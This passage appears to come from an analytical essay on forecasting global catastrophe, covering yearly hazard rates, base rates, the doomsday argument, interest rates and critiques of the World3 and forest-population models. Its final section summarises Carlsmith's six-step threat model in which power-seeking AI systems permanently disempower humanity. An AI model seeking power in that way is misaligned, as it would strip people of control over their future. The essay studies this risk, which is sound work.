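
P(by year T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

and the yearly rate behind a published probability P is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The 2008 Oxford questionnaire gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, which was 92 years away. That leaves an 81% chance of survival. The 92nd root of 0.81 is about 0.9977, so the hazard rate is about 0.23% a year. Dividing 19% by 92 gives 0.21%, which is close, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as probabilities rise. For a 50% risk over 97 years, it gives 0.52% a year when the correct rate is 0.71%.

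Converting estimates to yearly rates can reverse their ranking. Aird (2020) compiled a database of published estimates and calculated yearly rates for many of them. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% over five centuries, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at 17% over one century. Leslie's total is higher, but his yearly rate is 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for Ord. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds that "our present civilization" would not survive the century, which is equivalent to 0.71% a year. The conversion adjusts only for time, so Rees's figure still refers to a different event from Leslie's.

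It also shows how a forecast should change as time passes. Someone who accepted the 2008 figure of 19% and has learned nothing since should now give about 16% for the 74 years from the end of 2026 to 2100, because 18 of the years it covered have passed. A forecaster who still says 19% has in effect raised their estimate of the yearly risk by about a quarter.

### Checking a series against itself

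When a group forecasts the same event for several dates, its forecasts imply a separate rate for each interval between the dates. AIRO's AI models gave a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. If none happens by the end of 2030, the chance of avoiding one for the next 20 years is therefore 0.94 / 0.9953 = 94.4%. The twentieth root of that is a 99.71% chance of avoiding one each year, or a hazard rate of about 0.29% a year.

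The table applies this calculation to the main series, including LEAP's conditional forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gave 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid.

| Forecasts of an AI-caused global catastrophe | Yearly rate to end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
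| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

All of these series are coherent, because the probability never falls from one date to a later one and so no rate is negative. Converting them to rates shows beliefs that are hard to see in the published figures. AIRO and LEAP disagree most about 2031 to 2050, when AIRO's rate is more than three times LEAP's, compared with about twice after 2050. The superforecasters' rate rises about thirtyfold after 2030. That would make sense if they expected dangerous AI to arrive around then, but they may just have written 0.01% for 2030 to mean "no".

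AIRO's shorter-range figures look odder. Subtracting the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for AI from its figure for any cause leaves about 0.03% for everything else in the 12 months from September 2026, roughly 0.18% a year from September 2027 to the end of 2030, and 0.10% a year over the following two decades. It is hard to see why nuclear war and pandemics would become six times as dangerous in late 2027 and then much less dangerous in 2031.

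Part of the jump could come from the definition, because a famine after a nuclear war might take more than a year to kill a tenth of humanity. Subtracting medians is also a rough method. Even so, AIRO's 12-month figure can't be treated as a yearly rate for the rest of the decade.

### Hazards that rise and then fall

A constant hazard rate suits a danger that doesn't change, such as an asteroid strike, but it is a poor assumption for a new technology. The hazard from AI, for example, starts near zero because early systems can't do jobs where mistakes could be catastrophic, such as running a power station. It rises as the technology becomes more capable and more widely used, and may later fall as engineers learn from accidents or governments build defences. A forecaster who converts a 12% risk by 2100 into a flat yearly rate and uses it to calculate the risk by 2030 will probably overstate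 the near-term danger.

Forecasts of engineered pandemics show a similar pattern. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converted into yearly rates the XPT's forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts' cumulative probabilities were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which give yearly rates of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters' rates barely changed over the same periods, at 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%.

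Clancy calls such a period of higher risk a "time of perils", and notes that it could favour faster science if the discoveries that end the danger also arrive sooner. But Clancy treats the pattern as weak evidence, because only 14 biosecurity experts took part and most of the changes are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

Some forecasts put the highest annual risk in the early years. In comments published by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster cites Metaculus as giving a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of that probability falling by 2035. That is roughly 0.23% a year up to 2035 and 0.04% a year afterwards. AIRO's forecasts show nearly the opposite pattern, with a peak after 2030. The two sets of forecasts would support quite different decisions about whether to spend money on prevention now or in fifteen years.

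A forecaster's hazard rate can fall over time even if they don't expect the world to become safer. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI can't cause a catastrophe and 10% sure that it carries a 5% risk every year. Their hazard rate for the first year is 0.5%. If 50 years then pass without a catastrophe, their probability for the pessimistic theory falls from 10% to under 1%, and their hazard rate falls to about 0.04%, though nothing about AI has changed. Most of the risk in their forecast comes early because that is when they would find out which theory is true.

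### What the survival of the species can show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to limit how high the natural extinction rate could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, which makes a higher rate unlikely but possible. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and applying the same 10% threshold to that period gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

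The true rate could be far below these upper bounds. Over the 74 years to 2100, the limit based on *Homo sapiens* is less than 0.1%, and the limit based on the genus is less than 0.01%. Anyone who puts the probability of extinction this century at several per cent must therefore expect nearly all of the risk to come from human activity, and the fossil record can't be used to estimate that risk.

The record of human survival is also a poor guide to the risk of collapse. An eruption that killed a third of humanity 100,000 years ago would not have ended the species. A natural disaster that a few thousand scattered foragers could survive might still bring down a civilisation that depends on power grids and grain shipments, which the foragers did not have.

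A deeper problem with any record of survival is that nobody can observe their own species' extinction. If disasters wiped out intelligent life on 999 of a thousand inhabited planets, historians on the remaining one would find an unbroken record of survival and might conclude that their world is safe. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, gives the example of a species that needs water. It can only find itself on a wet planet, so it can't learn from its own planet how common dry ones are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow".

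Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this bias and judged it unlikely to change their bounds. Evidence from other species supports their judgement, since humans could have existed to study those species whether or not they had survived. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies an extinction rate of around one in a million a year, in line with the bounds. The bias is also much weaker for lesser catastrophes, because an event that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive to record it.

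### States and technologies as reference classes

History has far more examples of states ending than of species ending. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans roughly fit a constant hazard of about 0.45% a year. Treating the modern world as one more empire would give it a 29% chance of ending by 2100. Simpson cites an estimate of about 400 years based on past civilisations, which would give a 17% chance.

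The rate of collapse may not be constant. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) examined 324 premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. A forecaster who accepts this has to decide how old global civilisation is, and it has no obvious starting date.

A larger difficulty is that the end of a state is often a much smaller event than a global collapse. A dynasty may fall, or a conqueror may take over tax collection, while most farmers keep farming. The Eastern Roman Empire lasted for nearly a thousand years after the Western Empire ended in the fifth century. Dozens of states have ended over the past five thousand years, while the world's population has grown enormously.

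To estimate a global collapse rate from local ones, forecasters must assume how likely regions are to collapse together. Suppose the world consists of ten regions, each with Arbesman's hazard of 0.45% a year, or about a 37% chance of collapsing within a century. If they collapse independently, the chance that all ten do so in that century is about 0.004%. If one region's collapse always brings down the rest, the global risk is at least 37%. Trade and shared technology make joint collapse more likely than it was for Rome and Han China, but they also let an undamaged region send help. We can't tell from the lifetimes of ancient states which effect is larger.

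For AI, forecasters have to use even looser comparisons. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) considered classes such as the effect of human intelligence on other species and the behaviour of corporations. The starting probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were chosen and how they were interpreted. Freitas Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as fantasy, although most of the classes don't support odds of doom above 50%. That conclusion is fair, but the range is so wide that a forecast has to depend almost entirely on other evidence.

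*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that base rates remain relevant despite new technology. People have developed many technologies, and none has yet caused a catastrophe by the essay's definition, so novelty alone can't justify a probability far above the historical rate. A forecaster who thinks AI warrants a much higher figure has to explain how it differs from earlier inventions, such as in its ability to act without an operator. The essay also notes that many disasters had several causes, and that the worst epidemics struck populations already weakened by famine. Adding separate rates for famines and epidemics would therefore count some disasters twice.

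### Laplace's rule for events that have never happened

A frequency of zero is an awkward starting point, since few people would conclude that an event is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 / (n + 2) that it will happen in the next year. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every possible annual rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The probability of at least one event in the next m years is then m / (n + m + 1). Over more than one year, this is lower than the result of applying the first year's probability to every year, because each year without an event is further evidence that the rate is low.

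The formula's result depends on when the trials begin. The table applies the formula to human extinction, with one trial per year up to the end of 2026.

| Counting starts | Years without extinction | Risk in the next year | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.04% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 1.2% | 47% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 17% | 94% |

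All three rows apply the same rule to the same event. The last row's answer is absurd because, with only four years of record, it comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, which puts the risk in the first year at 50%. The long-range figures depend mainly on the starting date and hardly change when the trials are months instead of years.

Simpson warns against picking a recent landmark after the fact, because there will always be some recent invention to start from, and a short record will always make the end look near. This warning applies to 1945, which may seem a more reasonable starting date because nuclear weapons created a new way to destroy civilisation. Laplace's rule is most useful when the trials resemble one another and the starting assumption is at least believable, and neither condition holds for extinction by a new technology.

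### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also estimates how long humanity will last from how long it has lasted so far. The physicist J. Richard Gott's 1993 version, which Aird lists, gives a 95% chance that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Reasoning from years gives a probability of about 0.04% for the period to 2100, nearly the same as the first row of the table.

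Simpson counts births instead. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If people have no reason to think they were born especially early or late, they can treat their place in the order of births as a random draw. Being among the first 1% of all humans would then be as surprising as having a blood type that only 1% of people share. So a total of more than 10 trillion births is unlikely.

Simpson's formula for the number of future births B, given r births so far, is

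p(B | r) = r / (B + r)²

Adding up the probabilities for every number of future births up to B gives B / (B + r) as the chance that humanity ends within the next B births, where r is the number of past births, about 100 billion. At 140 million births a year, there would be about 11.8 billion births in the 84 years from 2016 to 2100, so the chance of humanity ending in that time is 11.8 / 111.8, or about 10.5%. Simpson also allows the number of past births to be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which raises the risk to 13%, or roughly 0.2% a year. The median forecast is that humanity will last about another 700 years, by which time there would have been as many future births as past ones.

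Apart from the extra 1, B / (B + r) is the same expression as Laplace's m / (n + m + 1), with births in place of years. The results differ so much because few people were alive for most of history. One year adds only 0.0005% to the age of the species, but it adds 0.14% to the number of humans ever born. Even someone who accepts the general approach therefore has to explain why they count births rather than years.

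The most common objection concerns the random draw. If one theory puts the total number of humans at 200 billion and another puts it at 200 trillion, a person born around number 100 billion is a thousand times more likely to have that position under the smaller total. But the larger total arguably makes that person a thousand times more likely to exist at all, because it contains a thousand times as many people. The two factors then cancel, and the person's birth rank gives no reason to expect an early end.

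Simpson replies that a universe with more observers need not contain longer-lived civilisations. The same number of observers could live in many small civilisations, and many more of them would then have a birth rank near 100 billion. In that case, a preference for universes with more observers would not favour a long human future.

This works if the total number of observers doesn't depend on how long civilisations last, so that shorter lifespans mean more civilisations. If the number of suitable planets fixes the number of civilisations instead, longer-lived civilisations add observers, and the two factors cancel again. Simpson's calculation relies on the first assumption, and nobody has the astronomical evidence to check it.

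Another objection is that a farmer in 8000 BC could have used the same reasoning to predict an early end and would have been wrong. Simpson accepts this, since a method that is right 98% of the time must fail for the 2% of people at the extremes. The argument's practical weakness is that it leaves out everything people know about the actual dangers. Its estimate of the yearly risk falls when the birth rate falls but doesn't change when someone invents a new weapon. The 0.2% figure is at best a starting point for someone who knows nothing about nuclear weapons or AI.

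### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money when their expectations are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis), argued that people who expected transformative AI soon would save less, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in 2040, and even less if they expect to be dead by then. Fewer people would then be willing to lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise.

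A standard equation from economics shows the size of the effect:

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A 50% chance of extinction over 30 years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.3% a year, so it should add about 2.3 percentage points to r. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the entire real yield on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many people in the field believed, or markets were mispricing it.

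One reply is that, as with tournament prizes, nobody can collect on a correct bet on extinction. An investor who expects extinction can borrow money and spend it early, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow, and a few worried people can't move the world's interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that such an investor could still profit if other people became worried before the catastrophe. Whether they would notice in time is less certain if the catastrophe is sudden.

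People who expect to lose their jobs to AI might also respond by saving more and buying shares in the companies that build it. This would lower interest rates and could hide the effect of expected growth or extinction on them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that would mean investors had lowered their estimates of growth or of the chance of extreme outcomes, which would be an odd response to news that AI was improving.

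Even if markets priced the risk of extinction perfectly, real interest rates could be used to test only very high estimates of it. A high real rate could reflect fear of extinction, hope of a boom, or heavy government borrowing. The hazard rates in the AIRO and LEAP forecasts, between about 0.06% and 0.29% a year, would raise real rates by at most about 0.3 percentage points, even if every catastrophe were an extinction. Bond yields often move that much within a few months for unrelated reasons. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, but they can't show whether AIRO or LEAP is closer to the truth.

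## Estimating collapse with simulation models

Simulations include the causes of a collapse, which historical rates leave out. A modeller writes equations for how population, food, forests or factories affect one another, chooses the starting values, and has a computer calculate what follows year by year. The output is one path that the future would take if the equations and numbers were right, and although it can include precise dates, it doesn't give any probability.

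### Turning a path into a probability

To get a probability, the modeller has to add randomness to a model, run it many times and count the runs that end in collapse. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) did this with HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), a small model of a society that lives off natural resources. It ran each setting 1,000 times, using random shocks to represent wars, disasters and migrations. When people depleted nature slowly, no run ended in collapse. At four times the optimal rate of depletion, fewer than 1% of runs collapsed under weaker shocks, but more than 40% did within 1,000 years under stronger ones.

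The modeller chooses the strength of the shocks, so the resulting probability of collapse partly depends on that choice. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which simulates civilisations that collapse and recover, describes its number for outside threats as a "narrative-level judgment". Running the simulation turns that judgement into a precise-looking result but adds no evidence about the threats.

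Randomising a model's inputs also leaves its equations unchanged. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) adds environmental damage to HANDY. The simulated population always collapses if the damage is permanent, but it may survive if nature can recover, even after a delay. Running only the version with permanent damage, however many times, would never show that the population could survive. Uncertainty about whether the equations have the right form is called structural uncertainty. It matters more than random shocks in the two simulations people cite most often as forecasts of collapse.

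### How World3 works

A team at MIT built the World3 model for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and industrialists. World3 simulates the world as a single unit from 1900 to 2100. Its main variables are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

Two feedback loops produce exponential growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which is used to build more factories. Deaths and the wearing out of machinery counteract this growth. Agriculture links population and industry, because people need food and farms need tractors, fertiliser and irrigation from industry.

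Growth ends because resources run down. As mines and oilfields become poorer, industry has to spend more of its capital to extract the same amount, which leaves less for farms, health services and new factories. Eventually investment no longer replaces the machinery that wears out. Industrial output falls, food production follows, and the death rate rises.

The simulated world in World3 overshoots its limits instead of levelling off below them because people respond late. Families take a generation or two to adjust their size to a change in income, and pollution causes harm years after its release. The overshoot also lowers the limits, since resources used up during the boom can't support anyone afterwards.

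American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes the standard run, in which resources run out by the middle of this century and industry, food and population decline steeply. With twice the initial resources, pollution causes the decline instead, only a few decades later.

Doubling the supply of a resource helps little when its use grows exponentially. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. It would then run out after about 72 years. Twice as much would last about 94 years.

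In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington explains that collapse in World3 means later generations would be significantly worse off than earlier ones. It doesn't mean extinction, though the population falls by about half in many runs. That decline may be too gradual to count as a global catastrophe.

### Comparing World3 with the data

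Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four World3 scenarios with real data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. Some variables can't be measured directly, so Herrington used carbon dioxide levels and plastic production for pollution, and estimates of the remaining fossil fuels and 21 metals for resources. A scenario could count as the closest fit for a variable if its value was within 20% of the real one and its rate of change was within 50%, a limit Herrington relaxed slightly for industrial output.

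| Scenario | Main assumptions | Outcome in World3 | Variables it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and limits on industrial growth | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

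The counts add up to 20 because Herrington credited every scenario that tied for a variable, and two variables had no acceptable fit. Only one of the two leading scenarios ends in collapse, so Herrington called the result inconclusive on collapse, though growth stops within a decade or so in both. The ranking is also fragile. For human welfare, the technology scenario ranked first only because its error in the rate of change was below 50%, while two others had errors of 62% and 67%. Herrington notes that another year of data could change this.

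In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, published online in 2023, Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted World3 to fit eight data series covering up to 50 years: population, industrial output, food, carbon dioxide, fossil fuel use, education, human development and humanity's ecological footprint. They had a computer vary 35 selected parameters one at a time and keep the values that brought the model closest to the data. Population counted most towards the overall fit because its data are the most accurate.

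The recalibration reduced overall error by 18% compared with the original business-as-usual scenario. In the recalibrated scenario, industrial output peaks at about the present day. Food and population peak a few years later than in the original, and pollution peaks about 50 years later, near the end of the century. Nebel and colleagues conclude that resource depletion causes a collapse "between 2024 and 2030".

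Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The share of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The fit also became worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubled. The overall fit can improve because errors in different parameters offset one another, even if no parameter becomes more accurate.

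### A good fit before the turn

Dennis Meadows, who led the MIT team, defended World3 in the 1970s by citing its fit with trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976). The model can now be compared with fifty more years of data, but almost all of it comes from the period of growth, when scenarios with very different futures look the same.

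In the resource example, annual use is identical for the first 72 years whether the world started with 250 years' worth or 500. A model could therefore match the consumption figures perfectly without showing whether the resource is about to run out or will last another two decades. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) makes a similar point about World3, noting that the data on population and industrial output would also fit a plain exponential curve, which never turns down.

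Nebel and colleagues could not determine total resources from the data, although this quantity largely determines when the model's collapse begins. When their search started with double the original value, it ended 30% above the original. When it started with the original value, it ended slightly below it. The overall fit was nearly the same in both cases. Nebel and colleagues also warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and say that the model's relationships hold only for the "rising edge", since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse.

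Earlier dates for collapse have already passed. *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (Turner 2012) found that the data still matched the standard run, in which collapse comes by about 2015. In July 2021 the *Guardian* reported, based on Herrington's work, that growth could stop around the end of the decade, with collapse about ten years later in the worst cases. This is the origin of the "collapse by 2040" claim often attributed to MIT.

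The date comes from one of several scenarios, and nobody has said how likely that scenario is. Herrington's counts can't be used to estimate this. Half of the 20 best fits belong to scenarios that end in collapse, but that doesn't make the chance of collapse 50%, because adding a fifth scenario could lower that share without making collapse less likely.

### What random inputs add to World3

Estimating a probability of collapse with World3 would require running it with many different inputs. Heath and colleagues did this with the 1972 version, running it a million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges based on the original data. Where the data were too sparse to give a range, they assigned a standard deviation of 5% to 20%, depending on the number of sources.

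Population varied widely between runs, with the middle 90% covering a range of 3.76 billion people by 2030. But more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. This supports the MIT team's argument that World3 shows tendencies and does not predict dates. They compared it to knowing that a ball thrown in the air will come down without knowing exactly when or where.

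This does not mean that collapse has a 95% chance of happening. All million runs use World3, which has no separate stock of renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues concede that this makes a collapse nearly guaranteed. The runs also assume that society keeps behaving as it did in the early 1970s or before and adopts no new policies. The comparison with a ball assumes that limits on resources act as reliably as gravity, which critics dispute.

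Heath and colleagues drew every parameter independently, which also assumes that a change in one doesn't make a change in another more likely. Vermeulen and de Jongh found in 1976 that the population collapse could be averted by changing three parameters by 10% each from 1975 onwards: how much capital industry needs, how long that capital lasts and how much output people consume. Independent draws would rarely combine all three changes. If 10% were one standard deviation for each parameter, the chance of all three moving at least that far in the right direction would be about 0.4%. A government or a technology could move all three at once, which makes the favourable outcome far more likely than it is under independent draws.

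Turner repeated the critics' changes and still got overshoot and collapse, according to *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020). Herrington wrote this thesis under an earlier surname and based the paper on it. The thesis also notes that the 1972 book did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, contrary to a common claim.

Economists objected more to the model leaving out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and encourage people to use less, find more or switch to something else. Herrington replies that several scenarios already assume very fast technical progress and still end in decline. This fairly answers critics who say the team ignored technology, but it doesn't show that the team got the size of the response to scarcity right. Later evidence on resources supports the critics. Heath and colleagues found far more remaining than in the standard run, and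 Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, has accepted that fossil fuels proved more plentiful than the team assumed.

*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) reasonably concludes that World3 was suited to illustrating ideas, but that its makers presented it as something more scientific and its critics attacked it as a prediction. World3 helps explain how delays can turn growth into overshoot, but it doesn't produce a number that can be compared with the forecasts from LEAP or AIRO.

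### A model of people, forests and the Sun

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, do give a number. They put the chance that civilisation avoids a catastrophic collapse at less than 10%, even on their most optimistic estimate. Their model has two equations for people and forest:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R_c) − a₀NR

N is the world population and R is the area of forest in square kilometres. In the first equation, the population grows by up to 1% a year (r = 0.01), and more slowly as it approaches βR, the number of people the remaining forest can support. β is the number of people each square kilometre can support. In the second equation, forest regrows by up to 0.1% a year (r′ = 0.001) towards its original area R_c, 60 million km², while each person clears a fixed fraction a₀ of the remaining forest every year. Bologna and Aquino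 set a₀ at 10⁻¹².

As people clear the forest, the ceiling βR falls while the population is still rising. The population eventually peaks when it meets the ceiling, then drops. Bologna and Aquino call the peak the "no-return point".

A random process for technology offers the only escape:

dT/dt = αTξ(t)

T is the level of technology, measured by energy use. The variable ξ switches at random between 1, when technology grows, and 0, when it stands still. The growth rate α is 0.345, which doubles T every two years of growth, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips. A run succeeds if energy use reaches the Sun's total output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before the population peaks. The number of successes for each setting comes from 10,000 simulated random histories of technology.

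The average time to reach that threshold is (2/α) × ln(T/T₁), where T₁ is today's energy use, about 10¹³ watts. The factor of 2 comes from assuming that technology grows only half the time. T/T₁ is 4 × 10¹³, whose natural logarithm is 31.3, and 2/α is 2/0.345, or 5.8, so the average time is about 180 years.

Population peaks sooner than that for both main values of β. The point of no return comes after 22 years if β is 170 and after 130 years if β is 700. A few histories that happen to have little stagnation could still succeed at β = 700, which is where the "less than 10%" comes from. At β = 170, none succeed unless α is above 1.5.

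### Testing the "less than 10%"

Bologna and Aquino call β = 170 the more realistic value. They get it by dividing an estimated maximum population of 10 billion by the original 60 million km² of forest. But at most about 40 million km² of forest remains, which could support only 6.8 billion people at 170 per square kilometre. They put the population at 7.5 billion, so by their first equation it should already have been shrinking when the paper came out.

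The plotted version begins in 2000 with six billion people, so the 22 years end in 2022. Solving the equations from that start gives a peak barely above six billion. The real population passed eight billion in November 2022 and kept growing, so the forecast failed a clearer test than most forecasts of collapse get.

The other value, 700, comes from recent population growth and passes this test easily, since today's forest could then support 28 billion people. Other assumptions still make collapse more likely. The paper gives deforestation as about 200,000 km² a year, but it rounds a₀ up to 10⁻¹², which implies 300,000 km² a year with 7.5 billion people and 40 million km² of forest.

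The technology figures are inconsistent too. In the simulations, technology grows for four years on average and then pauses for one, roughly like American expansions and recessions. It would therefore grow 80% of the time, and the average time to success would be 31.3 / (0.345 × 0.8), or about 113 years, which is before the 130-year point of no return. Yet the reported success rate is under 10%, possibly because those runs start from today's larger population, which brings the peak forward.

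The model's strangest assumption is its definition of success, which requires humanity to use 40 trillion times as much energy as it does now to survive. Humanity can't survive by clearing less forest, because the model holds a₀ constant. The model also assumes that energy use doubles every two years, which is far too optimistic. If energy use grew by 2% a year instead, the formula would give an average of about 3,100 years. These two errors push the result in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel.

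Bologna and Aquino acknowledge that the model is simplified and that its constant rates are a rough approximation. They defend the constant rates by arguing that little is likely to change within a few decades without a strong collective effort. But a year later, in *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (2021), they let the growth rate r decline over time, as it has since the 1960s.

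| | β = 170 | β = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| People that 40 million km² of forest can support | 6.8 billion | 28 billion |
| Years to the point of no return | 22 | 130 |
| Chance of avoiding collapse, 2020 paper | None | Under 10% |
| Chance with constant population growth, 2021 paper | Very low | 10–20% |
| Chance with slowing population growth, 2021 paper | Very low | Over 90% |

At β = 700, slower growth delays the moment when the population meets the falling ceiling, which gives technology time to reach its threshold. Below β = 600, it makes hardly any difference. This one realistic correction changed the result from near-certain collapse to near-certain survival, but only for a value of β that Aquino and Bologna consider a remote possibility. The size of the correction is unclear, because the abstract has the growth rate falling by 1.7% a year and the main text by 0.017%. With the second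 figure, the growth rate would fall by only about 2% over 130 years, far too little to explain such a large effect.

### Assumptions that fix the answer

The second equation shows why the model's forecasts are so pessimistic. Forest regrows by at most r′, or 0.1% a year, while people clear a fraction a₀N of it each year. Clearing exceeds regrowth whenever N is greater than r′/a₀ = 0.001/10⁻¹², or one billion people. Above that number, the forest keeps shrinking and the ceiling on population keeps falling, whatever the value of β.

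Humanity passed one billion in the early nineteenth century. If run at any time since then with these constants, the model would have implied a coming collapse, and β affects only how soon it arrives. The 10,000 random histories determine whether technology advances fast enough to avert the collapse, but the threat of collapse comes from the assumption that each person will always clear the same fraction of the remaining forest.

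Bologna and Aquino took their equations from a model of Easter Island, whose inhabitants supposedly cut down the island's trees and then died off in large numbers. Badoual and colleagues note that recent research has disproved that population crash. The equations could still describe some other place, but Easter Island is no longer evidence that they describe the world.

World3 is far more detailed, but its omission of renewable resources has a similar effect. Both groups of modellers varied many numbers but not the decisive assumption, so the spread of their results doesn't include the main uncertainty. Anyone using such a percentage has to allow separately for the chance that the model is wrong. A good start is to find the assumption that would reverse the result if it were false, and check the evidence for it. In Bologna and Aquino's model, that assumption is that people in 2100 will clear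 forest at the same rate as between 2000 and 2012.

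## Breaking the risk into conditional steps

A forecaster can list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and give each one a probability, instead of building the decisive assumption into an equation. Readers can then see which steps the answer depends on and substitute their own numbers where they disagree.

### Multiplying along a chain

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that a whole story comes true. For a story with three steps, it is

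P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying the forecaster's 20% chance of nuclear war by the 30% chance of collapse after one gives 6%. The total risk is slightly higher, at nearly 7%, because collapse could also happen without a war. A chain covers only one route to collapse, so its product is a minimum for the total risk.

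The conditions matter because steps in the same scenario often share a cause. Suppose that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is equally likely to be easy or hard. Three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, so each has an overall 50% chance of failing. One failure is evidence that alignment is hard, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82%, and two failures raise the chance of a third to 89%. The chance that all three fail is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%. Multiplying the three 50% chances ignores the shared cause and gives only 12.5%.

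### Six steps to a catastrophe by 2070

The chain that other forecasters have used most is in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each of its six premises is conditional on the ones before it:

1. Capable systems: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
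2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Hard alignment: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Major damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
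6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these premises 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5% and described as unstable. The product was about 0.1% with low values for every premise and about 40% with high values, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

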